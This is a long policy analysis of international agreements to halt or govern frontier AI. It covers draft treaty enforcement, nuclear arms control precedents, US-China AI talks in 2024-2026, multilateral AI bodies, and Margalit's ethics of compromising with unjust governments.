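The halt that MIRI proposes relies heavily on restricting trade with countries that don't join. Those countries would get neither chips nor the machines to make them, and their existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would also ban imports of AI services from these countries, so that foreign companies couldn't undercut members' companies by skipping safety rules. If this did not work, members could add wider sanctions and sabotage. Researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work would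 risk arrest.

Countries that joined would get access to the members' computing clusters for permitted uses, and poorer ones would also get technical help and help paying for monitoring. The members would also pay for former AI developers to do safer research. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, did something similar for former Soviet nuclear scientists so that they would not sell their skills to other states.

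These measures could work well on a country that depends on American or Chinese trade. They would do much less to restrain the United States or China, because the United States designs most of the chips, China is learning to make its own, and few countries could afford to stop trading with either. Each country's main reason to stay in the agreement would be the fear that leaving would lead the other to resume the race.

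American chip controls could still be an important part of the bargain. A sanction gives a government a reason to comply only if it expects compliance to end the sanction. Amodei's plan would keep the controls throughout the cooperation, so they would give China no reason to comply. But if the United States lifted them altogether, it couldn't take back the chips it had sold, and China could then leave the agreement with more computing power than it had before.

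One solution is to give a country benefits that others can withdraw if it stops complying. Scher and colleagues mention chips that work only while several parties keep renewing their licences, and computing centres located in third countries, which could seize the centres if the owner left the agreement. They also suggest that American and Chinese officials could each install switches in the other country's clusters to shut them down permanently. These arrangements would give each government a dangerous amount of power over the other's economy, and the draft treaty doesn't require them.

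Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft leaves most chips in place, so a state that abandoned it might be able to build a dangerous system quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might make that take a decade or more, but the world would lose much of the AI it already uses.

States that gave up an AI programme might also ask for protection. West Germany and Japan could do without nuclear weapons partly because the United States promised to defend them. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A government offered a similar assurance for giving up its AI programme would want to know exactly which states would fight to defend the country.

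### Force as a last resort

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues allows a party to take "Protective Actions" against anyone, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. These can include sabotaging a project with cyberattacks, seizing its chips, or bombing its hardware. Except in an emergency, the party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

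Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and limit harm to civilians where practical. It can't be a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States and China each have a veto there, so either could block a finding against itself, while smaller members could not.

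A country outside the treaty would not have consented to being bombed. The UN Charter takes precedence over other treaties, and most international lawyers would probably not regard a training run as an armed attack that justifies self-defence. The United States and China could ask the Security Council to authorise a strike, but Russia, France or Britain could veto it.

The most serious objection to Article XII is that it could start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the 2010 cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. But neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, and North Korea faced sanctions rather than military strikes after its first nuclear test in 2006.

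MIRI replies that governments that understood the danger might attack a project anyway, and that the treaty is meant to prevent this by giving them other ways to address their fears, such as inspections and a dispute procedure. A state suspected of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues say many agreements leave the possibility of force implicit. They state it explicitly because a clear threat deters better, and because the text can then limit how states use force.

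In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines that North Korea, with around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds a secret data centre. He argues that the United States and China should warn it to shut the site down or have it destroyed with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear strike, since that would end badly for it, but thinks the two countries should go ahead despite the risk. He rules out using nuclear weapons against a data centre. He also stresses plain warnings, because wars have started when a government misjudged what others would fight for, as Saddam Hussein did before he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

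This reply is fairly strong if the violator is a weak state facing both superpowers together. It hardly helps if the violator is the United States or China, and neither MIRI nor Yudkowsky explains how one could bomb the other's data centres without starting a war between them.

Even against a weak state, the case for force depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose a strike carried a 2% risk of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people, an expected loss of 20 million lives. If the project had a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, leaving it alone would carry an expected loss of 800 million. If the chance were one in ten thousand, the expected loss would be 800,000, and the strike would be far more dangerous. Two governments could read the same intelligence report and reasonably disagree about whether to strike.

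Even without a treaty, states might attack each other's AI projects, as the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction predicts. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call such a threat "unilateral and coercive", while AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* justifies it as self-defence. Under a treaty, members would at least have agreed to the rules in advance. But a treaty might also make an attack easier to justify, including for a government that wanted to attack for other reasons.

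### The Baruch Plan

When Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to control nuclear energy to the United Nations in June 1946, he attached two conditions. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would keep them until the controls were working, and no country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator from punishment.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would remain. Without the veto, the Soviet Union could expect the United States and its allies to outvote it. But under Gromyko's proposal, the Americans would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan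 that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Better terms might not have saved the plan, because Stalin already had a bomb programme and was very unlikely to let foreign inspectors move freely around the country. The dispute over who should act first could easily return with AI. It should be less severe than in 1946, since the United States and China both already have advanced models and could stop large training runs on the same day. But China would be opening its data centres to a rival that still had better models. If each side declared a few sites before either declared them all, each would have less to lose by going first.

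Like Gromyko, Scher and colleagues would keep the veto. Under their draft treaty, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of both Washington and Beijing, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. This makes the treaty easier for both to sign. But if one refused an inspection, that refusal might be the only warning the other got, and the government that was refused would have to decide alone whether to resume the AI race.

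### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, avoided the question of who disarms first by treating countries unequally. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep theirs for the time being, and the other parties promised never to acquire any. In return, the five promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and all parties could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes this access as a kind of compensation.

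About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, because the United States also protected its allies and pressed some of them, including Taiwan and South Korea, to stop their nuclear weapons programmes.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from the rules meant to penalise outsiders, largely because the United States wanted it as a partner. Members of an AI agreement would face the same temptation to exempt a large and friendly country that refused to join.

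North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and first tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Years of sanctions haven't made it give up its weapons. The treaty may have slowed it down, since the first test came 21 years after it joined, but it did not stop a determined government that was willing to live in isolation.

The world has so far survived with nine nuclear powers, but supporters of a ban on superintelligence think it could not survive even one uncontrolled superintelligence. Their treaty would therefore have to work better than the most widely accepted arms control treaty. One advantage they have is that a superintelligence that escaped control would kill its makers too, whereas a nuclear weapon makes its owner safer in some ways. But as Scher points out, governments don't yet generally see AI as dangerous in the way they see nuclear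 weapons.

### States without frontier AI

Many countries came to resent the unequal bargain over nuclear weapons. Indian officials called it "nuclear apartheid". The five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament but set no deadline, and more than fifty years later they all still have their weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. It has been in force since January 2021 (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, 2026), but no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

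Countries without frontier AI could make a similar complaint about a freeze. The limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues apply to the United States and China as well, which is fairer than the nuclear bargain. But companies that had already trained models above the limit could keep using them, while an Indian or Brazilian company could not train one as good. Restrictions on chipmaking would also keep these countries from building their own chip industries. The two countries furthest ahead would decide when the freeze ended.

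Supporters answer that without an agreement, most of these countries would probably fall further behind, and they would bear the risks of a race they had no part in. Supporters add that under an agreement, these countries could still use existing open-weight models and develop AI for particular purposes such as medicine, and that access to shared computing clusters would give some of them more computing power than they have now.

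The first answer is sound for most countries, but weaker for one like India, which might hope to catch up. The value of the last depends on whether the leading countries keep their promise. A treaty could make that more likely by specifying each member's share of computing time, instead of making a vague promise like the one on disarmament.

Money could help too, as it did with the Montreal Protocol. Scher warns that AI is a far larger industry, comparing a market of about $10 billion for ozone-destroying chemicals with Nvidia's stock value of $4 trillion in 2025. The real gap is smaller, because the first figure is yearly sales and the second is the value of a company. Compensation would only have to cover what each country gave up, which might be modest for a country with no frontier AI companies.

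### Whether democracies keep their promises better

Both China and democratic countries might abandon an AI agreement. Americans often doubt that China would keep one, because no court, opposition or free press could hold the Communist Party to it. Democracies have abandoned other agreements, often after an election. The Canadian government that ratified the Kyoto Protocol did not adopt the policies needed to meet the country's target. The next government gave up on the target and announced in 2011 that Canada was leaving. The United States signed the protocol under President Clinton and rejected it under President George W. Bush, who also withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences. The United States has since joined the Paris climate agreement, left, rejoined and left again.

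Authoritarian governments have broken agreements without withdrawing from them. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2017 China's foreign ministry said that the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, a treaty still in force, no longer had any practical significance.

Political scientists disagree about whether democracies keep their commitments more reliably than autocracies, and most of the research is on military alliances. Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) studied alliances between 1816 and 1944 and found that democracies were less likely to break their promises when war came. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004) found the opposite, and argued that changing majorities make democracies less reliable. Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009) found that autocracies were more likely to break an alliance after a new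 leader came to power with support from different groups, but that such a change made little difference in democracies.

Alliances are an imperfect guide to AI treaties, because allies promise to fight, while parties to an AI treaty would promise to refrain from something. States also choose which agreements to sign, so a government that keeps all its promises may have made only promises that were easy to keep. The research does not justify assuming that either the United States or China would be the more reliable partner.

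How a state breaks its commitments may matter more than how often. If the United States gave a year's notice before leaving, China would have time to respond, but it might not if the United States cheated in secret. Long notice periods therefore help when a new government wants to leave, and inspections help detect secret cheating. Legislatures can also make withdrawal harder. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and it could do the same for an AI treaty.

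China has no comparable check, though it has had the same leader since 2012. If the 2009 study is right about autocracies, China's commitments may be most at risk when Xi Jinping, who is 73, hands over power to someone with different supporters.

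## What governments have agreed so far, and how far it binds them

Since 2023, governments have signed several declarations about AI, a human rights convention and an agreement to found a new international organisation. It is hard to name one that a major power has clearly broken, but this may only mean that they require very little.

### Compliance and depth

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave the classic version of this warning in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had observed that states keep most of their treaties, usually without being threatened, and had concluded that clear wording and practical help matter more than penalties. Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to sign, and tend to choose ones that require what they already meant to do. They proposed judging a treaty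 by its depth, which is how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. Stricter rules need harsher penalties, so the success of shallow treaties that have no penalties doesn't show that a deep treaty could work without them.

Suppose that no company plans a training run of more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations next year. If governments agreed to forbid runs above 10<sup>28</sup>, all of them would comply, but the agreement would have no depth, because it would not change any company's plans. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> would force companies to cancel projects, and some governments would be tempted to let one continue. Compliance would be worse, but the world might be much safer.

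An agreement's depth, or how much it changes what states do, is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a state would have done without it, though the state's earlier laws, budgets and statements give some idea. It also helps to ask who would notice a violation, what the violator would lose, and which states that build frontier AI have not joined.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

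On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, which makes it their clearest agreement on AI. But it seems to have required little change, because American policy already required a human in such decisions and there was no public sign that China meant to hand them to a machine. Neither side can check the other's promise without seeing its nuclear command systems, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. The statement sets no penalty for breaking it, and Russia did not join it.

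The Lima statement probably didn't change what either army did that year. It may matter later, if automation becomes more tempting, because a general who wanted a faster system would have to ask the country's leader to break a public promise.

Talks between the United States and China are also easy to interrupt. In July 2024, China suspended discussions on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Making agreement on one subject depend on concessions on another is known among diplomats as linkage, and either government could do the same with AI.

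### The Washington summit of September 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials believe such talks would give Washington useful knowledge of China's progress and vulnerabilities. That prospect also gives Beijing a reason to say little in the talks.

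On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. The American side kept controls on chips and chipmaking machines out of the talks, although those controls were the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

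At the end of Xi's subsequent state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet by November, while the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" that would next meet in November. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House also reported an agreement to refer to AI as "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still used "AI".

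This difference would be trivial in most documents, but it could cause trouble in an agreement about incidents, because researchers and treaty drafts reserve "superintelligence" for systems that don't exist yet. Under that definition, a promise to report "SI incidents" would currently cover nothing. The Trump administration seems to mean AI in general, and one sentence in the agreement could make that clear.

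The visit had other results that bear on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders would work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

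### What the incident channel would have to do

Two months after the summit, neither government had publicly explained what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article quotes Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

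The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem in a 1971 agreement that required each to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. An officer on duty could apply that rule immediately, but could not do the same with a rule about "serious" AI incidents.

If an agent run by a Chinese company shut down the computers of a hospital group in Ohio, the channel between Beijing and Washington would, like any duty to notify, be of no use until the company noticed. Beijing would then have to decide whether to admit that the company's agent was responsible. Still, a quick call could matter a great deal if American officials were already treating the shutdown as an act of war.

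The record of older hotlines is mixed. During the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, and President Johnson used the line to Moscow to explain why American aircraft were flying towards it. But in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders have often withheld contact during disputes, which is when American officials most want it. A few routine test calls each year would be an easy way to find out whether the AI channel is any different.

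The channel has a little more depth than the Lima statement, because a government that used it would have to reveal something embarrassing that it could have hidden. But there is no penalty for failing to report, and a government that kept quiet could always argue that the incident was not serious enough to report.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

On November 10, Bessent spoke of keeping human judgment in command and said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes points out that China's public summary of the Dialogue mentioned neither subject.

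Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), presents Xi's call for human control of AI only as his own opinion. The agreement it reports is that officials will draw up an action plan for the U.S.-China relationship as a whole. According to EconoTimes, China's foreign ministry also said that Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it described no specific safety mechanism. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

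Bessent went much further the next day in a television interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By his account, the presidents had settled that people must always be "involved" when SI makes a military decision of any kind. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip.

Perhaps Xi did agree to this and preferred not to publish it. Or Bessent may have heard a general remark about human control and described it as a military promise. Nothing either government has published shows which happened. An omission from a Chinese readout is weak evidence by itself, since readouts are always selective. But both governments published the same sentence after Lima and did not do so after Shenzhen, so the newer promise, though broader, is much less firmly on record.

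How much the promise would change either country's behavior would depend on its wording. Bessent spoke at one point of "any" military decision and at another of "major" operations. If the promise covers only the decision to start a war, both countries would have kept it anyway. If it covers each strike by a swarm of drones, both might have to redesign weapons they are already buying. "Involved" is just as vague, because it would include an officer who approves five hundred targets an hour without looking at them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so American officials could probably claim to comply with almost any version of the promise.

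### Chips, global rules and the same week

On November 16, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few while they tried to build their own. He also called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, warning that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

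The talks survived all this, which may be encouraging. Bessent argued that the understanding on military AI has nothing to do with competition, and Beijing did not cancel the meeting over the chips. But neither country had given up anything in the AI talks, so neither had anything to gain by breaking them off. If Downs and colleagues are right, that may be why the talks survived. They will face a harder test when keeping a promise means holding back a model or a weapon.

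Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen to declare that nuclear war must never be fought. The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin admitted, according to Reuters, that nobody would have to comply with the declaration. China has always rejected three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. China could use the same argument against a freeze on frontier AI, where it also has fewer chips and weaker models.

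Neither government seems to have published any results from a November session of the Dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the trade truce. They could reach a useful result on AI in little time if officials brought them a short list of incidents to report, with the names of the offices that would send and answer the alerts.

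### Agreements among larger groups

Several wider bodies also deal with AI. The table compares what each adds to its members' duties, and which leading AI power is missing.

| Agreement or body | New duty | Checking and penalty | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harm by AI | States report to a conference of the parties; no penalty | China; the United States has signed but not ratified |
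| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Take part in a new organisation | None announced | United States |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | None | None | United States opposed the panel |
| Summit declarations, since 2023 | None in law | None | China in Seoul; United States and Britain in Paris |

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first treaty devoted to the subject. Britain, the EU and the United States, then under Biden, signed on the first day. The parties must assess the risks that AI systems pose to people's rights and give victims of serious harm a way to complain. They must also protect democratic processes, including fair access to public debate.

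The convention's duties are legally binding, but they leave out most of what a treaty on frontier AI would cover. The convention applies fully to public authorities, while each state may choose how to deal with private companies. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research on systems not yet in use is mostly exempt, so a company could train an extremely dangerous model largely outside the convention's rules. In the EU, the AI Act already goes further, so joining the convention changes little there.

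China took no part in the negotiations. It could join only if the existing parties unanimously agreed to invite it, and its government could hardly promise in good faith to protect free public debate. Governments that share a political system can make more detailed promises about it, but in this case China, the main rival in frontier AI, does not share that system.

On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will be based in Shanghai and work to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Governments of every kind could accept that aim, and Xinhua mentions no limit on what a member may build.

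AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. These make up 28 of the 29, so hardly any Western state can have signed. Apart from China, none of the countries that Xinhua or AsiaOne names builds frontier AI or makes the most advanced chips. The organisation could still become important if China used it to offer members computing power or to write technical standards, which Xi called for the day after the signing. Its rules would then spread through trade and aid, as American rules often have.

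### The United Nations and the summits

The UN has the widest membership and the least power over the subject. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions. The first, proposed by the United States and co-sponsored by China, was on safe and trustworthy AI. The second, proposed by China and co-sponsored by the United States, was on helping poorer countries build up their AI. In August 2025 the Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess evidence without recommending policy, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss what to do. The first meeting was held in Geneva in July 2026.

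The Assembly restricted the panel to non-military AI. In February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN.

The panel has no depth, since it places no demands on any state. It could still affect the race between the United States and China. In the simple model of two racing states, each holds back only if it believes the danger is high enough, so a scientific assessment that both trusted could make a deeper agreement possible. That would require the government that plays down the danger to be willing to consider the panel's findings, but the United States voted against the panel's membership before the panel had reported anything.

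At the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, recognised that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised in Seoul to publish safety policies before the next summit, but not all of them did.

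The next host, France, called its meeting the AI Action Summit. About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement in Paris in February 2025 on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and Vice President JD Vance told the audience that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Nearly ninety countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and China both signed, but its main themes were economic benefits and wider access, and its commitments were voluntary. Barrett's trade-off between joining and depth fits this series well, because the texts with the most signatures contained the weakest commitments on safety.

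### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

Many people who want a deep agreement defend shallow ones as a beginning. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, describes the emphasis on contacts between officials and on crisis management as an effort to make the present stability more durable (Associated Press, republished by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

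The best precedent for these agreements is probably the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. It was only a political commitment. One of its milder provisions asked states to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. In Stockholm in 1986, the same states lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and doubled the notice period to 42 days. They also gave each other a right of inspection that the host could not refuse. Four years later, NATO and the Warsaw Pact agreed to limit their tanks and aircraft in Europe. Each step relied on definitions and contacts from the one before. But the process took fifteen years, and it might have stopped at the first step if Mikhail Gorbachev had not come to power.

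Critics reply that a shallow agreement can replace a deep one. Leaders who have announced a dialogue can tell worried voters that they are dealing with the problem, which eases the pressure on them. Climate policy supports this view. In the UN climate convention of 1992, rich countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to the 1990 level, and three decades later the world's emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher. They might have risen further without the convention, but it did not develop into an adequate treaty in time.

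Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that cooperation tends to go deeper if a few states that want a lot of it begin, and admit others later on the same terms, than if everyone joins at the start. This is an argument against the large AI summits. But the approach is hard to apply to AI, because the states that most want strict rules don't build the strongest models, and the United States and China, which would have to begin, are not keen on such rules.

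It seems more useful to ask whether a step produces something a later agreement would need. A working incident channel would give the two countries an agreed definition of an incident and officials who know each other. If they tested the same model by the same method, they would have the start of a common standard. Another declaration that AI should benefit humanity would produce none of these, and it would take up some of the leaders' limited attention.

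The ozone agreements suggest that governments also need evidence of danger and the prospect of a substitute before they accept limits. In March 1985, states signed a framework convention that required little more than research and exchanging information. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve the use of the main chemicals responsible. The framework gave negotiators a forum and a shared set of facts when the evidence arrived, though it did not persuade governments to make the cuts. The prospect of substitutes for the chemicals made the cuts affordable. Governments have no such substitute for frontier AI, and a dangerous system might leave them far less than two years to negotiate.

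## When compromise with a government one finds unjust is justified

The AI agreements that governments have signed so far require so little that hardly anyone has had to wonder whether signing them was right. A more demanding agreement, such as one to stop large training runs everywhere, might require Washington to leave China's political prisoners out of the talks and Beijing to admit inspectors from a country it accuses of bullying the world. Each would be making promises to a government it considers unjust, and many of its own citizens would call that a betrayal.

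### What a compromise is

The philosopher Avishai Margalit (2006), in *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, uses a story from Genesis to distinguish compromise from ordinary bargaining. Abraham wants to buy a burial place for his wife from a man called Ephron. If the site is worth 450 shekels to Abraham and 200 to Ephron, any price in between leaves both better off. They settle on 400, so Ephron gains 200 shekels and Abraham gains 50. Margalit calls this a compromise only in an "anemic" sense, because any price in the range would count as one, even a price that gave Abraham no gain.

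In a full compromise, which he calls "sanguine", the two sides are deadlocked, and each believes that with enough effort it could get everything it wants. Each gives something up without being forced to by the other, and each accepts that the other's point of view deserves some weight. Such disputes usually involve principles as well as interests. A consensus differs from a compromise because the parties already think the same outcome is right, and a surrender differs because only one of them gives anything up.

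A deal between the United States and China to divide a year's supply of chips would be a bargain over interests. A shared wish to keep machines from launching nuclear weapons is closer to a consensus. A treaty that limited AI training but did not address Chinese political prisoners or American air strikes would be a compromise, because each side would be dropping a demand it thinks is just.

People often disagree about whether an agreement was a compromise or a surrender. Under the Munich agreement of 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia. Winston Churchill compared it to a robbery at gunpoint in which the robber demands two pounds and settles for slightly less. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, believed he had made a real compromise. Margalit agrees, because he thinks the gun was pointed at Czechoslovakia, but the compromise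 came at that country's expense. Margalit also observes that people tend to see their own concessions as sacrifices and belittle the other side's, so even a fair AI treaty would probably look like surrender to many Americans and many Chinese.

### The argument for compromise

The case for compromising with an unjust government has four premises. The agreement would greatly lower a risk that threatens everyone, including the people who live under that government. It cannot work without that government. Its concessions do not make the other parties complicit in a grave wrong. And no alternative with fewer drawbacks would lower the risk as much. If all four are true, refusing to compromise would leave everyone in greater danger, probably without achieving the demand that motivated the refusal.

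The argument also assumes that a government may set aside a just demand to prevent a great harm. Margalit defends this in the case of war, saying that a peace can be justified without being just, and that peace can outweigh the pursuit of justice. Someone who thinks a government must never make terms with injustice will therefore reject the argument, whatever the risk.

The more a government gives up for an agreement, the more the agreement must lower the risk. Suppose that a treaty would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 4%, and that dropping a demand for the release of prisoners would raise the chance of getting the treaty from 50% to 60%. The concession lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of six percentage points, or 0.6 points. That is still a very large benefit if the catastrophe would kill everyone, but a negotiator who credited the concession with all six points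 would exaggerate its value tenfold. By the same reasoning, a declaration that changes nobody's plans cannot justify a serious concession, however terrible the danger it mentions.

The interests of people living under an unjust government matter in judging a compromise with it, because the compromise seems to abandon them. A dissident in a Chinese prison would die in a global catastrophe along with everyone else, and so has a reason to want a treaty that reduces that risk, even without supporting the Communist Party. This reason is not decisive, since some people might accept a small risk of death to avoid a tyranny that could last for generations.

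An agreement on frontier AI needs both the US and Chinese governments, but for now the argument for compromise does not apply to a dictator whose country has few chips and no leading AI company.

A government looking for a less objectionable option should consider milder versions of the same agreement, as well as rival strategies such as deterrence. A negotiator's claim that Beijing will never sign without a certain clause is a guess until someone has tried to get the signature without it.

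### Rotten compromises

Philosophers have argued most about when making a concession amounts to taking part in a grave wrong. In his talk *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), Margalit answers with the idea of a rotten compromise, which he defines as an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation that does not treat humans as humans. He argues that such a regime attacks the basis of morality, so governments must avoid rotten compromises "come what may". He thinks very few political compromises are rotten, and that others may be shabby but still worth making for the sake of peace.

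Margalit's main example is the United States Constitution. To bring the southern states into the union, the framers let the import of slaves continue until 1808 and required free states to return escaped slaves. Margalit holds the framers responsible because abolition was what he calls a live option in the 1780s. He does not blame ancient kings for accepting slavery, because nobody around them was proposing to end it. An offensive clause may spoil an agreement a little, like a fly in soup, or ruin it, like a cockroach. He judges that slavery ruined this one.

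The framers could reply that a union would end slavery sooner than separate states would. Margalit accepts this defence only if relief comes within a generation, because nobody may sacrifice one generation's lives for the happiness of the next. In his view the limit was about twenty years, and in 1808 only the import of slaves ended, not slavery itself. The same test is useful for an AI treaty that might last for decades. If a clause worsened some people's oppression, the promise that their grandchildren would be safe from superintelligence would not be enough to excuse it.

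In the earlier lectures, Margalit calls the "come what may" in his slogan an overstatement and allows a rotten compromise if it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. Read literally, this exception might not cover a deal to prevent an AI from killing everyone quickly and without malice. But it would be strange to permit a rotten deal that saved people from torture and forbid one that saved the same people's lives. Asked in 2009 about deals with an inhuman regime that had nuclear weapons, he said they might be acceptable if the regime was using the weapons to coerce others, and that he had no general rule. A Commonweal review of his book also finds several ambiguities in his thesis, including how much a regime's degree of evil should affect what others may sign with it.

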